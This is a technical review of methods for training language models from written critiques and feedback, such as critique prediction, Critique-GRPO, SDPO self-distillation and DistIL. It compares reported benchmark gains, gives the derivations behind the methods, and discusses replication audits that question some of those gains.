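Good critiques make this problem worse, and the model would learn least from the most helpful ones. Suppose the model solves a problem on one in eight first attempts, and critiques raise its success rate to 95%. With groups of eight, the chance of no update is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. At a success rate of 99%, it is 92%.

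Using the average score of the first answers as the baseline fixes this. If one first answer in eight is right and all eight second answers are right, each second answer gets a weight of 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. The update becomes zero only when the first answers are all right too. With either baseline, the update is correct on average, apart from a constant factor, but with the second-answer baseline it is often zero.

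The importance weights cause a different problem because the weight for a whole answer is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound. On competition problems from AIME 2024, the log ratio between the two policies averaged 142 for a whole answer, or a factor of about 10⁶². With weights that extreme, almost every sampled answer contributes almost nothing to the update, and a very rare one would dominate it.

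Song and colleagues therefore drop the weights and use

E[ (R(y₁) − b) · ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀) ], with y₁ drawn from π(· | x₁).

This makes the updates far less noisy but biases them away from the gradient of first-attempt success. They move the model towards successful answers that it wrote after reading a critique, including ones it could never have reached without the critic's information. If the critic reveals a number that the model can't work out, the model may learn to state that number with no basis. The researchers' prompt also tells the model not to mention the critique or its earlier attempt, since it would otherwise learn to write as if it had received a critique.

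In tests on Knights and Knaves puzzles and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, dropping the weights worked better than two ways of clipping them. The first-answer baseline also beat the second-answer baseline. Fine-tuning only on correct second answers, much as ILF does, performed worse than either baseline because it ignores wrong revisions. All these updates give one weight to the whole revised answer, whereas some other methods train the model to match, token by token, a copy of itself that has read the critique.

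### Predicting the critique

The second method trains the model to write the critique. For each answer, the update raises the probability the model assigns to the critic's actual words, given the problem and that answer. Song and colleagues add this objective to ordinary multi-turn training with a weight of 0.2.

Training a model to predict critiques uses their text more directly than training it on revised answers does. A model that learns to predict "the second step is wrong" for one answer may also predict it for other answers with the same step. But a person can be a good film critic without being able to direct, so it isn't obvious why learning to predict critiques should improve a model's answers.

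Song and colleagues base their explanation on the internal features that a model uses both to answer and to criticize. When a model succeeds with probability ε, finding even the sign of one component of the reward gradient takes on the order of 1/ε answers, or about 1,000 at a success rate of 0.1%. Even the successes may provide information about only a few features. Critiques of failed answers provide information about other features if they are varied enough. The theorem assumes that answers keep coming from the starting model. It proves that critiques change features that rewards leave almost untouched, but not that these changes raise the score.

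Training a model to predict critiques seems to work only when the reward is used as well. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, a model's score on five mathematics tests fell from 27.0% to 9.1% after it was trained only to write brief, general critiques.

A model that can predict critiques can also criticize its own answers when it is in use. Song and colleagues let a model revise its answers up to five times using its own critiques. Critique prediction made self-revision more effective, but most of the improvement came in the first few rounds.

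### Gains by task

The learner was Llama 3.1 8B. The critic was Qwen3-235B, which has about 30 times as many parameters and wrote critiques of under 200 words. The table shows results for first answers, without any critique. The first seven rows show the percentage of correct answers, and the two writing tests are scored from 1 to 10.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO, single answers | GRPO, multi-turn | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
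|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO problems | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath problems | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024, trained on DAPO problems | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
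| AIME 2024, trained on DeepMath problems | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains over single-answer GRPO are very large on the puzzles and modest on mathematics. The same program generated the training and test puzzles, so a method that the critic explains during training also works on the test. Critiques also helped the model stop repeating the same answer. On Shortest Path, the model trained with single-answer GRPO kept answering "infeasible" whatever the grid, while a critic could point to an open square.

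To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each one with a bare statement of whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then did clearly worse, so the gains did not come only from a second try. But the critic was much larger than the learner, so it could also teach things the learner could not have discovered from ratings alone. Song and colleagues did not train a learner on the large model's own solutions, so the experiments don't show how much critiques add to ordinary teaching by a stronger model.

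On LitBench, a method that rewrote the prompt without changing the model's weights scored 8.25, which covers most of the gap between GRPO's 6.83 and the best result.

### Asking for praise

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* describes a method, called a feedback-conditional policy, that trains a model on answers and their critiques and needs no revised answers. During training, the model sees the critique before the prompt and learns to reproduce the answer that received it, whether good or bad. After training, the prompt begins with praise such as "correct and clear", and the model writes the kind of answer that would earn that praise.

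For a critique c and an answer y, the ideal policy again follows Bayes' rule:

π(y | x, c) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · P(c | x, y),

where π_ref is the starting model and P(c | x, y) is the probability that the critic writes c about answer y. Suppose the starting model writes an excellent answer 1% of the time and a mediocre one otherwise. The critic praises 90% of excellent answers and 10% of mediocre ones. If the prompt contains praise, the ideal policy writes an excellent answer 8% of the time. Developers can then collect answers written under praise, get fresh critiques and train again, which raises the share to 45% and then 88%.

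The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, with GPT-5-nano as the critic. The first stage, which used a fixed set of answers, raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 27.0% to 28.8%, while fine-tuning on correct answers alone reached 30.4%. Repeated rounds with fresh critiques then raised the feedback-conditional policy to 38.7%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO. On three tests of general reasoning, the policy reached 47.8%, compared with 47.5% for the best method that used ratings.

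These results are a tie. An otherwise similar run with a different update schedule reached only 35.3%, so the schedule mattered much more than the choice between critiques and ratings. The model did learn what the critiques meant, since it solved 68.5% of MATH500 problems when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when it contained a harshly negative review. Praise for brevity led to shorter and shorter answers until training became unstable.

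The training objective works "without scalar rewards", as the title says, but the procedure as a whole does not. For the first stage, the researchers used correctness to choose one right and one wrong answer to each problem. They also used numerical scores to decide which critiques counted as praise.

### Adding critiques where ratings fail

*Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ratings and adds critiques only when every answer in a group has failed, because the model would otherwise learn nothing from that group under GRPO. The model reads a critique of each failed answer and revises it, and some of the revisions join the group, with correct ones taking priority. If one correct revision joins eight failures, the average score is 1/9, so the revision gets a weight of 0.89 and each failure gets −0.11. The method also gives extra weight to words in a revision that the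 model would rarely have written without the critique.

The table shows average accuracy on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. GPT-4o wrote the step-by-step critiques for Qwen2.5-7B.

| What the model reads after a failure | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (best GRPO variant) | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| "The generated solution is incorrect." | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| The same, plus the right final answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
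| A step-by-step critique | 47.1% | 68.3% |

The one-sentence version of the critique contains no more information than a failing grade, yet it accounts for more than two fifths of the gain over GRPO for both models. That share comes from trying again and from the changes to the training objective, while the rest depends on the critique's content.

A separate comparison added the changes one at a time. Adding revised answers raised the average for Qwen2.5-7B by 0.6 points, choosing better ones added 0.7, and giving extra weight to unfamiliar words added 3.1. That weighting applies only to revised answers, so the 3.1 points depend partly on the critiques. But the gain also shows that using critiques well depends heavily on the details of the training method. Fine-tuning on correct revised answers without reinforcement learning, which is close to ILF, reached only 35.2%.

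The eight-test averages also include two small tests, AMC 2023 with 40 questions and AIME 2024 with 30. Qwen2.5-7B trained with Zhang and colleagues' method solved nine more AMC questions and two more AIME questions than it did when trained with the best GRPO variant. Those 11 questions account for 3.7 points of the 4.4-point average gain. On MATH500, the method scored slightly lower than GRPO.

The critic did not need to be a large model. Qwen2.5-7B reached 48.0% with critiques from a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write them, slightly more than with critiques from GPT-4o. Qwen3-8B reached 68.1% when it criticized its own answers, almost the same as with outside critiques. These results are evidence against the idea that critiques help only by passing on a stronger model's knowledge.

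Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *More Than a Score*, apply a similar method to product recommendation. A language model plays the customer and reviews each suggested item, and the recommender then revises its suggestion. They use GRPO to train the recommender on both the original and revised suggestions, and report more accurate recommendations on three sets of Amazon reviews. Because a language model wrote the reviews used as feedback, the result depends on how well it can imitate real customers.

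### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A critique costs more than a rating, and the comparisons above differ in how they deal with this.

| Comparison | Held equal | Not held equal |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, code | The 78 training problems | Human work: ILF used critiques of 172 failed programs and 44 human corrections |
| Chen and colleagues, summaries | Number of Reddit posts | Kind of human work, and model-written text: five revisions per post |
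| Song and colleagues | Learner and training problems | Number of answers and cost of feedback; they report no matching of tokens or compute |
| *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* | Learner and critic | Training stages: GRPO from the untrained model skipped the first stage |
| Zhang and colleagues | Learner and 4,000 training problems | Number of answers on failed problems and cost of feedback |

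The comparison between the feedback-conditional policy and GRPO came closest to equal feedback costs, because GPT-5-nano wrote the critique and the score in the same reply. This is a good way to compare what a model learns from each signal, but GRPO's cost includes critiques that it didn't use. In mathematics, an automatic check of the final answer would have been cheaper.

Comparing methods by how many training problems they use can be especially misleading. Zhang and colleagues point out that their method, trained on 4,000 problems, beat rating-based methods trained on 46,000. But they also found that giving GRPO eight times as many problems brought no significant gain. If extra problems help so little, needing fewer of them is not much of an advantage.

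The apparent advantage can change several-fold depending on the choice of unit. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter learner writes a 1,000-token answer. A critic the size of Song and colleagues', which uses 22 billion parameters for each token, reads it and writes 500 tokens, and the learner then writes a 1,000-token revision. Compared with rating the first answer automatically, this uses the same number of problems, twice as many answers and 2.5 times as many generated tokens. Reading and writing all the text takes nearly eight times as much arithmetic, not counting training. If people write the critiques, their time is likely to be the largest cost. Annotators in the code experiment took 27 minutes on average to write a critique and a corrected program.

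*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) shows how much the basis of comparison can matter, although it studies numerical scores for individual steps instead of written critiques. In one method it tests, the model writes several continuations from each step to estimate how good the step is. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this method beat GRPO at equal numbers of updates, but it ended 14.3 percentage points behind at equal numbers of generated tokens and 7.8 points behind at equal training time. Simply choosing problems that the model solves about half the time improved accuracy by 0.8 points at equal compute.

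The answer can also depend on how much compute is available. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compares GRPO with a method that trains a second network to predict rewards. The second network was worth the extra compute when compute was scarce, but when compute was plentiful, GRPO performed as well while using less. More generally, extracting more information from each answer is worthwhile when producing answers takes a lot of compute and updating the model takes little.

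Whether critiques are worth the extra compute depends largely on how often the model succeeds without them. At the compute ratio above, eight answers with critiques and revisions take about as much compute as 61 plain answers. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 tries, 61 plain answers have only a 6% chance of including a right one. If critiques raise its success rate to 10%, eight revisions have a 57% chance. But if the model already succeeds 10% of the time unaided, 61 plain answers are almost certain to include a right one, and the compute spent on critiques is hard to justify. This supports Critique-GRPO's policy of revising answers only when the whole group has failed.

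## Experiments that train a model to match a copy that has read the feedback

Much of the extra computation in learning from critiques goes into writing revised answers. A model can avoid this by reusing the answer it has already written. A copy of the model gets the feedback in its prompt and computes the probability it now gives each token of that answer. Training then moves the original model towards the copy's predictions. Researchers call this on-policy self-distillation, where "on-policy" means the model trains on answers it has just written.

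### Re-scoring the same answer

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced a version called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO, which several later methods build on. It has four steps:

1. The model, in the role of student, writes several answers to a prompt x.
2. Each answer y receives feedback f. In the coding tests this includes program output, such as an error message with a line number or a failed test with the expected result.
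3. The same model, in the role of teacher, gets a prompt that contains both x and f. It doesn't write a new answer. It goes through y and computes how likely each possible next token is at each position.
4. Training moves the student's predictions at each position towards the teacher's.

Song and colleagues also call their method self-distillation, but they train the model on new answers it writes after a critique. Re-scoring an old answer is much faster than writing a new one, because the model can process all the tokens in parallel.

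The loss for one answer is

L = Σ_t KL( π(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π(·|x, f, y_<t) ),

where y_<t is the part of the answer before token t. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), measures how much distribution p differs from q, and it is zero only if they are identical. Because the student's distribution comes first, this form is known as reverse KL. The update treats the teacher's predictions as fixed. Otherwise, training could reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

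The gradient of this loss has the same form as a policy gradient and differs from GRPO only in the weights, or advantages:

- GRPO: A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)
- SDPO: A_{i,t}(v) = log [ π(v|x, f_i, y_{i,<t}) / π(v|x, y_{i,<t}) ]

GRPO, used here without dividing by the standard deviation, gives every token of answer i the same weight. SDPO gives each candidate token v at each position t its own weight, which is positive if the feedback makes that token more likely and negative if less likely.

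In one example, the prompt asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and Qwen3-8B writes `return list(range(1, n + 1))`. The feedback is "Don't include n." It doesn't include a corrected answer, so the model has to work that out. The teacher gives most tokens about the same probability as before, and the main changes are where the range ends. Suppose the probability of "+" falls from 0.90 to 0.09, and the probability of a closing bracket in the same place rises from 0.05 to 0.80. Their advantages are then −2.3 and +2.8, and a token whose probability hasn't changed gets 0.

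The direction of the update depends on how the model interprets the feedback. If the teacher were prompted to predict the answer that had received the comment "Don't include n", the best prediction would be an answer that includes n. The feedback-conditional policy from the previous section learns to make this kind of prediction. SDPO instead presents program output to the teacher as feedback on an unsuccessful attempt and prompts it for a correct solution.

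### Results on code and science

The main test used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems published between February and May 2025. Training with SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

The model was tested on the same 131 problems it had trained on. Training used half of each problem's test cases, and the final score used all of them. GRPO was trained and tested the same way, so the comparison still shows which method learns a fixed set of problems faster. According to an audit, *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), SDPO's gains carry over to unseen test cases for the same problems, but not to new problems.

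Hübotter and colleagues also trained models on science questions and on choosing the right software tool for a request, and tested them on separate problems. SDPO had no written feedback here. A checker marked each answer right or wrong, and when an answer failed, the teacher read one of the model's own successful answers to the same question. After five hours of training, SDPO averaged about 70% across five tasks and two models, compared with about 67% for GRPO. Its largest lead by far was in chemistry, where Olmo3-7B reached 80.0% with SDPO and 57.5% with the better version of GRPO. When the researchers tuned the settings for each task separately, GRPO reached 67.7%. In biology, GRPO finished ahead with both models.

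The science results show that self-distillation can help a model learn more from ordinary pass-or-fail ratings by letting the teacher compare a failed answer with a successful one, but these results are not evidence about critiques.

SDPO works better with stronger models, presumably because the teacher has to interpret the feedback. Its lead over GRPO on the coding problems was small for the smallest Qwen3 models and grew with size, up to 8 billion parameters. With the older 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, SDPO did worse than GRPO.

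### What the teacher needs to read

SDPO differs from GRPO in that its teacher has more information and each token gets its own weight. To separate the effects of these differences, Hübotter and colleagues tested three versions of SDPO on the coding problems. The most detailed used separate weights for the 100 most likely tokens at each position, the second used only the most likely token, and the third averaged all the weights in an answer into one number. Accuracy fell with each simplification, but even the third version beat GRPO. So token-level weights help, and so does the extra information, even when it is reduced to a single number per answer. The teacher can give different numbers to two failed answers that a pass-or-fail checker would grade the same.

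A second experiment varied what the teacher read. The table shows accuracy on the coding problems, with students trained for up to 60 updates.

| What the teacher read | Teacher, before training | Student, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Program output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| One of the model's own right answers, if it had any | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the original attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

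Program output alone brought the student to about the level GRPO reached after 80 updates. The large gain came from combining program output with a right answer. Adding program output to a right answer hardly changed the teacher's score, but it raised the student's by 5.7 percentage points. A teacher can score well by copying the right answer in its prompt, so its score is a poor measure of how well it can locate a mistake in a different answer.

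Showing the teacher the original attempt made both the teacher and the student worse. With the attempt in its prompt, the teacher wrote new answers that produced the same program output as the attempt in 30.0% of cases, up from 10.1%, and the student's answers became less varied. Seeing the attempt seems to make the teacher more likely to repeat it, including its mistakes. This could be a problem for critiques written by people, which often refer to "the second paragraph" or "your last step" and make little sense without the original text. While re-scoring, the teacher sees only the part of the answer before the current token.

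The teacher also has to change slowly or not at all. When its parameters always matched the student's, training became unstable and accuracy never exceeded 36.1%. The best accuracy was 49.3% with a teacher that followed the student gradually and 48.8% with one that kept its initial parameters, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the teacher improving.

Re-scoring also did better than imitation. Fine-tuning on the initial teacher's successful answers, a method similar to ILF, reached 42.7% and required twice as many generated answers as SDPO for the same number of updates.

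### Learning before the first success

Program output can help when the model has no right answer to learn from and GRPO would make no update. Hübotter and colleagues chose 19 coding problems that Qwen3-8B rarely solves and trained a separate copy of the model on each, updating it after every 16 attempts. For nine of these problems, the untrained model had less than a 3% chance of finding a solution in 64 attempts. On these nine, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for sampling more answers from the untrained model and 35.6% for an untrained model that kept the feedback from earlier attempts in its prompt.

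At the start, the teacher's success rate was zero on most of the 19 problems. The teacher could still give the student useful guidance, because recognizing that one line causes an error is easier than writing a working program.

Hübotter and colleagues emphasize that SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to reach a 22% chance of success on the nine hardest problems. The average reduction was much smaller. If each unsuccessful search counts as 2,750 attempts, SDPO needed 1,739 attempts on average, compared with 2,180 for repeated sampling. SDPO was slower than repeated sampling on eight of the 19 problems.

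### How a better teacher can make the student worse

SDPO assumes that a student improves when it moves towards a better teacher. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that this assumption can fail even for one prompt with three possible answers.

Let p(y) be the probability that the student gives answer y, and q(y) the probability that the teacher does. The proof uses natural-gradient steps, whose size depends on how much the student's predictions change rather than its parameters. A small step of size η on the reverse-KL loss changes each probability to approximately

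p′(y) = p(y) − η · p(y) · [ log(p(y)/q(y)) − KL(p‖q) ].

Multiplying each change by the reward r(y) and adding up the results gives the change in expected reward:

−η · Cov( r(y), log(p(y)/q(y)) ),

where the covariance is over answers drawn from the student. The teacher's average reward doesn't appear in this expression. The student improves only if the answers it overuses, compared with the teacher, tend to be bad ones.

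The following case has the same rewards as the example in the proof but different probabilities. The last two columns show how fast each probability changes with step size under SDPO's reverse KL and under the forward cross-entropy that Agrawal and colleagues propose instead.

| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | Change, reverse KL | Change, forward cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.01 | 0.55 | +0.078 | +0.54 |
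| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.01 | −0.607 | −0.88 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.10 | 0.44 | +0.529 | +0.34 |
| Expected reward | | 0.455 | 0.555 | −0.225 | +0.100 |

A small reverse-KL step lowers the student's reward, even though the teacher's reward is higher (0.555 versus 0.455). The student's reward falls at a rate of 0.225 per unit of step size, so a step of 0.01 takes it from 0.455 to about 0.453. In the original example, the rate is about 0.194.

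The student rightly gives the mediocre answer less often, but most of the freed probability goes to the bad answer. The teacher is 55 times as likely as the student to give the excellent answer, but the formula takes the logarithm of this ratio, which is 4.0, and multiplies it by the student's probability of 0.01. The teacher is only 4.4 times as likely as the student to give the bad answer, but the student already gives that answer ten times as often as the excellent one, so the bad answer gains almost seven times as much probability.

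Something similar could happen if a program passes half its tests and a comment criticizes it for being too slow. The teacher might abandon the program's approach for a more ambitious one that either passes every test or crashes. The problem can also occur with pass-or-fail rewards, when a prompt has several right answers and the teacher abandons the one the student usually gives.

The failure need not be permanent. If the teacher stays fixed and the small steps continue, the student's reward in this case falls to about 0.32, then recovers and approaches 0.555 as the student comes to match the teacher. But training may stop before the recovery. In SDPO, the teacher also gradually follows the student, so the teacher may get worse too.

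### Credit for early tokens

The other proof that SDPO can fail concerns mistakes whose effects appear only later in an answer. Suppose a model tries to prove a statement by induction when induction can't work. The teacher may give the opening words about the same probability as the model does, but give many of the later steps a lower one. At each position, SDPO's gradient treats the preceding text as fixed, so these later differences don't make the model less likely to open with induction. The full gradient has a second term that uses the later differences to make that opening less likely.

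Agrawal and colleagues construct an example with two-token answers. The first token can be a, b or c, and only b earns a reward. The student and teacher both give these three options equal probability, and their predictions differ only for the token after a. Training with SDPO's gradient never changes the first token's probabilities, so the expected reward stays at 1/3. With the full gradient, the student learns to avoid a because its predictions after a differ from the teacher's, and the expected reward rises to 2/5.

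The full gradient does better in this example, but a small change makes it do worse. If the reward were for *a* instead of *b*, the full gradient would reduce the expected reward from 1/3 to 1/5, while SDPO's gradient would keep it at 1/3. Disagreement after a token is useful evidence against that token only if it tends to come from a real mistake. Hübotter and colleagues had tried the full gradient for SDPO and found no measurable gain.

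### Forward cross-entropy

The method that Agrawal and colleagues propose, DistIL, makes two changes. It replaces reverse KL with forward cross-entropy, and it uses the full gradient. For each answer the student writes, the loss is

L = − Σ_t Σ_v q(v|x, f, y_<t) · log π(v|x, y_<t),

where q gives the teacher's predictions. Minimizing this loss makes the student raise the probability of each token in proportion to the probability that the teacher gives it. In the three-answer case, a small step changes p(y) to p(y) + η · (q(y) − p(y)). The student moves straight towards the teacher, and its reward rises at a rate of 0.100, which is exactly the teacher's lead.

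The loss needs only samples of the teacher's continuations, while SDPO needs the teacher's probabilities. In principle, the teacher could therefore be a person or an outside model, but the experiments used only copies of the student.

Agrawal and colleagues prove three results about forward cross-entropy:

1. **Improvement.** A small natural-gradient step raises the student's expected reward whenever the teacher is better on average, provided that the student's parameters can represent a small move towards the teacher.
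2. **Regret.** After n rounds, the student's expected reward falls short of the teacher's by at most a constant times √(σ²HC/2) · (2C₀/n)^(1/4) + (μHC/2) · √(2C₀/n).
3. **Success rate.** For pass-or-fail rewards, minimizing the loss raises a lower bound on the log of the student's success rate, weighted by the teacher's success rate.

In the regret bound, H is the length of an answer in tokens, and C is the largest ratio between the teacher's and the student's probability for any token. C₀ measures how far apart the teacher and student are at the start. The variance σ² reflects how much the teacher's own choices vary in quality, and μ is the most that any single token can change the expected reward if the teacher writes the rest of the answer. If the teacher always makes the same choices, σ² is zero and halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. Otherwise it can take 16 times as many.

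The first two proofs don't cover the full method, because they leave out the term for later disagreement. That term can also steer the student away from openings that allow many reasonable continuations, because cross-entropy is high wherever the teacher's predictions are uncertain, even if the student's match them exactly.

The third result guarantees little for long answers. Suppose the teacher is right nine times in ten and the cross-entropy of a whole answer is 200, roughly the value for 500 tokens of fairly predictable text. The bound then guarantees only that the student's success rate is at least e^(−222).

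### Results for DistIL

The clearest test used 738 mathematics problems, each of which Qwen3-4B had failed 512 times in a row. The teacher read a reference solution to each problem, so this tests corrected answers rather than critiques. OPSD, another method in the comparison, also shows its teacher a reference solution. In this test, OPSD used forward KL, which has the same gradient as forward cross-entropy at each token, but it did not account for disagreement between student and teacher at later tokens. The table gives average accuracy on five separate mathematics tests.

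| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 66.4% |
| GRPO | 55.8% | 66.4% |
| Fine-tuning on the reference solutions | 52.4% | 65.2% |
| SDPO | 56.1% | 67.3% |
| OPSD | 57.1% | 67.4% |
| DistIL | 58.5% | 68.0% |

GRPO changed nothing because every answer failed. Imitating the reference solutions made both models worse, while training them to match a teacher that had read the same solutions made them slightly better. One likely reason is that the student trains on its own answers and doesn't have to copy an unfamiliar way of writing. The differences in results between the three self-distillation methods are small. They are consistent with both of DistIL's changes helping, though the methods may also differ in other details.

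On the science questions, where the teacher again read only the model's own successful answers, DistIL averaged 76.1% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 73.0% for SDPO and 71.1% for GRPO. With Olmo3-7B, the averages were 71.9%, 68.8% and 62.7%. The largest gains were in physics, where DistIL reached 80.8% and SDPO reached 72.4% with Qwen3-8B. But Hübotter and colleagues had reported 80.6% for SDPO on the same task with settings tuned for it, so the choice of settings may explain much of that gap.

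With program output on LiveCodeBench, DistIL scored 48.2%, SDPO 46.7% and GRPO 40.5%. DistIL beat SDPO by only 1.5 points, while both beat GRPO by more than 6.

Agrawal and colleagues also used materials science questions to test DistIL without its term for later disagreement. Accuracy was lower and less stable throughout training than with the complete method. But the complete method did not clearly outperform SDPO on these questions. It scored 76.2% against SDPO's 75.9% with Qwen3-8B, and 76.9% against 78.1% with Olmo3-7B.

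### Adding model-written critiques

Program output often shows that an answer failed but not which decision caused the failure. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that SDPO became much weaker when the model wrote only one answer per prompt. The teacher then had only program output to use, since no second attempt could supply a right answer.

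The RESD method turns program output into a critique for the teacher to read. After each failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and how to avoid it. It also adds general lessons to a running list, called the playbook, and removes lessons that have misled it at least as often as they helped. The teacher reads the reflection, the playbook, the program output, the original attempt and any earlier correct answer to the same problem, while the student sees only the problem.

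RESD helped most on a task where the model had to write programs in an unfamiliar language to check whether a string of symbols contained a given pattern. On 132 separate test problems, Qwen3-4B solved 0.4% before training, 1.0% after SDPO and 35.8% after RESD. These problems all follow the same few rules, so what the model learns from one failure applies to many other problems. Gains were smaller on the other tasks. For example, on the easier of two tasks simulating bouncing objects, accuracy was 4.3% with RESD and 1.0% with SDPO.

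Removing the critiques lowered performance. On the pattern task, programs passed an average of 77.0% of test cases with the full method, 60.7% without the playbook and 51.4% without reflections. The model wrote the reflections and the playbook itself, so the gain did not come from a stronger critic.

RESD also improved faster than GRPO early in training, using one answer per problem where GRPO used eight. Those counts exclude the reflections and playbook entries, which the model also has to generate. Later in training, RESD became less stable and lost accuracy on the easier bouncing task. The researchers suggest starting with RESD and switching to GRPO once the model succeeds often enough for ratings to be useful.

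*Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that take many actions in a row. In one example, an agent makes up a customer's details, and the system returns only a message that it can't find the user. The method condenses what happened later in the interaction into feedback on each turn, which the teacher reads. Using an eighth as many runs as GRPO, it did at least as well on three benchmarks.

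### Predicting the program's response

In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) train an agent to predict how software will respond to its actions while it also learns from a teacher that has read the feedback. The prediction task resembles Song and colleagues', but the agent predicts program output instead of critiques. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on separate test tasks. The customer-service figures count a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds.

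| Training | Customer service | Tasks across several apps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 22.6% |
| SDPO | 36.8% | 25.0% |
| SDPO with correct outcomes and success labels | 30.6% | 19.1% |
| GRPO | 39.1% | 32.1% |
| Self-distillation with prediction | 43.2% | 35.7% |

Giving SDPO's teacher the correct outcome and a success label made the student perform worse than it did before training. So adding information to the teacher's prompt doesn't always help, perhaps because the teacher starts to rely on facts that aren't available to the student when it has to act.

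The best teacher did not produce the best student. In customer service with the smaller Qwen3-4B, one weight on the prediction objective gave a teacher that solved 49.1% of tasks and a student that solved 36.5%. Doubling the weight lowered the teacher's score to 46.7% but raised the student's to 38.7%. Without the prediction objective, the teacher solved 30.1% and the student 29.4%. Training the model only to predict responses, without self-distillation, lowered its score from 27.2% to 20.1%.

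### Learning from users' replies

All of these experiments used program output, solutions or text that models wrote. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) applies the same method to messages from people. The teacher reads the user's next message and re-scores the answer before it. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a longer answer, and replies "I said YES or NO only." Tokens that become less likely once the teacher has read this complaint get a negative weight.

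Users' follow-up messages are plentiful, and nobody has to be paid to write critiques. But they are less reliable feedback than program output. A user may change the subject or add a new requirement, and the teacher would then give lower probability to tokens that were fine when the model wrote them.

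## Replications and audits of the reported gains

Many of the reported gains from self-distillation are a few percentage points on small open models. Robert and Qader's (2026) review, *One Symptom, Three Levers*, explains why such gains are easy to misread. One more right answer on a 30-question AIME competition adds over three points, and two runs of the same model with different random seeds can differ by as much as 15 points. Some models' pretraining data included older competition problems, and Qwen models are among those that can improve when trained with random rewards. Robert and Qader recommend giving the teacher irrelevant text or none, equalizing compute, testing on newer problems, and repeating the experiment outside the Qwen family. In autumn 2026, several groups published audits that included some of these checks.

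### New problems instead of old ones

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on the same coding problems they trained on. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, researchers from MIT and IBM trained on half of those problems and tested on the other half. They kept the original feedback prompts and ran 200 updates with four random seeds per model. The table shows accuracy changes in percentage points. For the training problems, it uses test cases the model had not seen.

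| Model | GRPO, new problems | SDPO, new problems | SDPO, training problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 | +18.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 | +17.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +2.6 | −9.9 | +16.7 |

SDPO's original advantage reappeared on the training problems. After 80 updates, about as many as in the original comparison, Qwen3-8B passed all the training test cases for 48.6% of these problems with SDPO and 43.8% with GRPO. GRPO overtook SDPO after about 160 updates on both Qwen models, but not on Olmo. On new problems, SDPO was already behind after 80 updates, when Qwen3-8B scored 30.1% with SDPO and 33.3% with GRPO.

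Each half contains only about 65 problems, so one problem is worth 1.5 points, and SDPO's small losses on the Qwen models could be due to chance. GRPO's lead over SDPO is less likely to be chance, since it is between 5 and 13 points on all three models. A training set this small is also easy to memorize, and SDPO might generalize better from thousands of problems.

The researchers also looked for memorization in the programs. They took eight programs per training problem, parsed each into a syntax tree and counted the distinct trees. Qwen3-14B wrote fewer distinct programs after training with SDPO than after training with GRPO. This is consistent with memorization, but a model that had settled on one good solution to each problem would show the same pattern.

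In a second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on one of five subjects (biology, chemistry, materials science, physics or tool use) and tested it on all five. The two methods performed almost equally in the training subject, averaging 66.1% for SDPO and 67.0% for GRPO, up from 49.6%. Training on any of the four sciences with SDPO lowered average accuracy in the other subjects by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by 0.9 to 1.6. After SDPO training on physics, for instance, accuracy on tool use fell from 57.9% to 12.5%, though the result varied greatly between seeds. When the training subject was tool use, SDPO instead raised average accuracy in the other subjects by 0.9 points and GRPO lowered it by 2.1.

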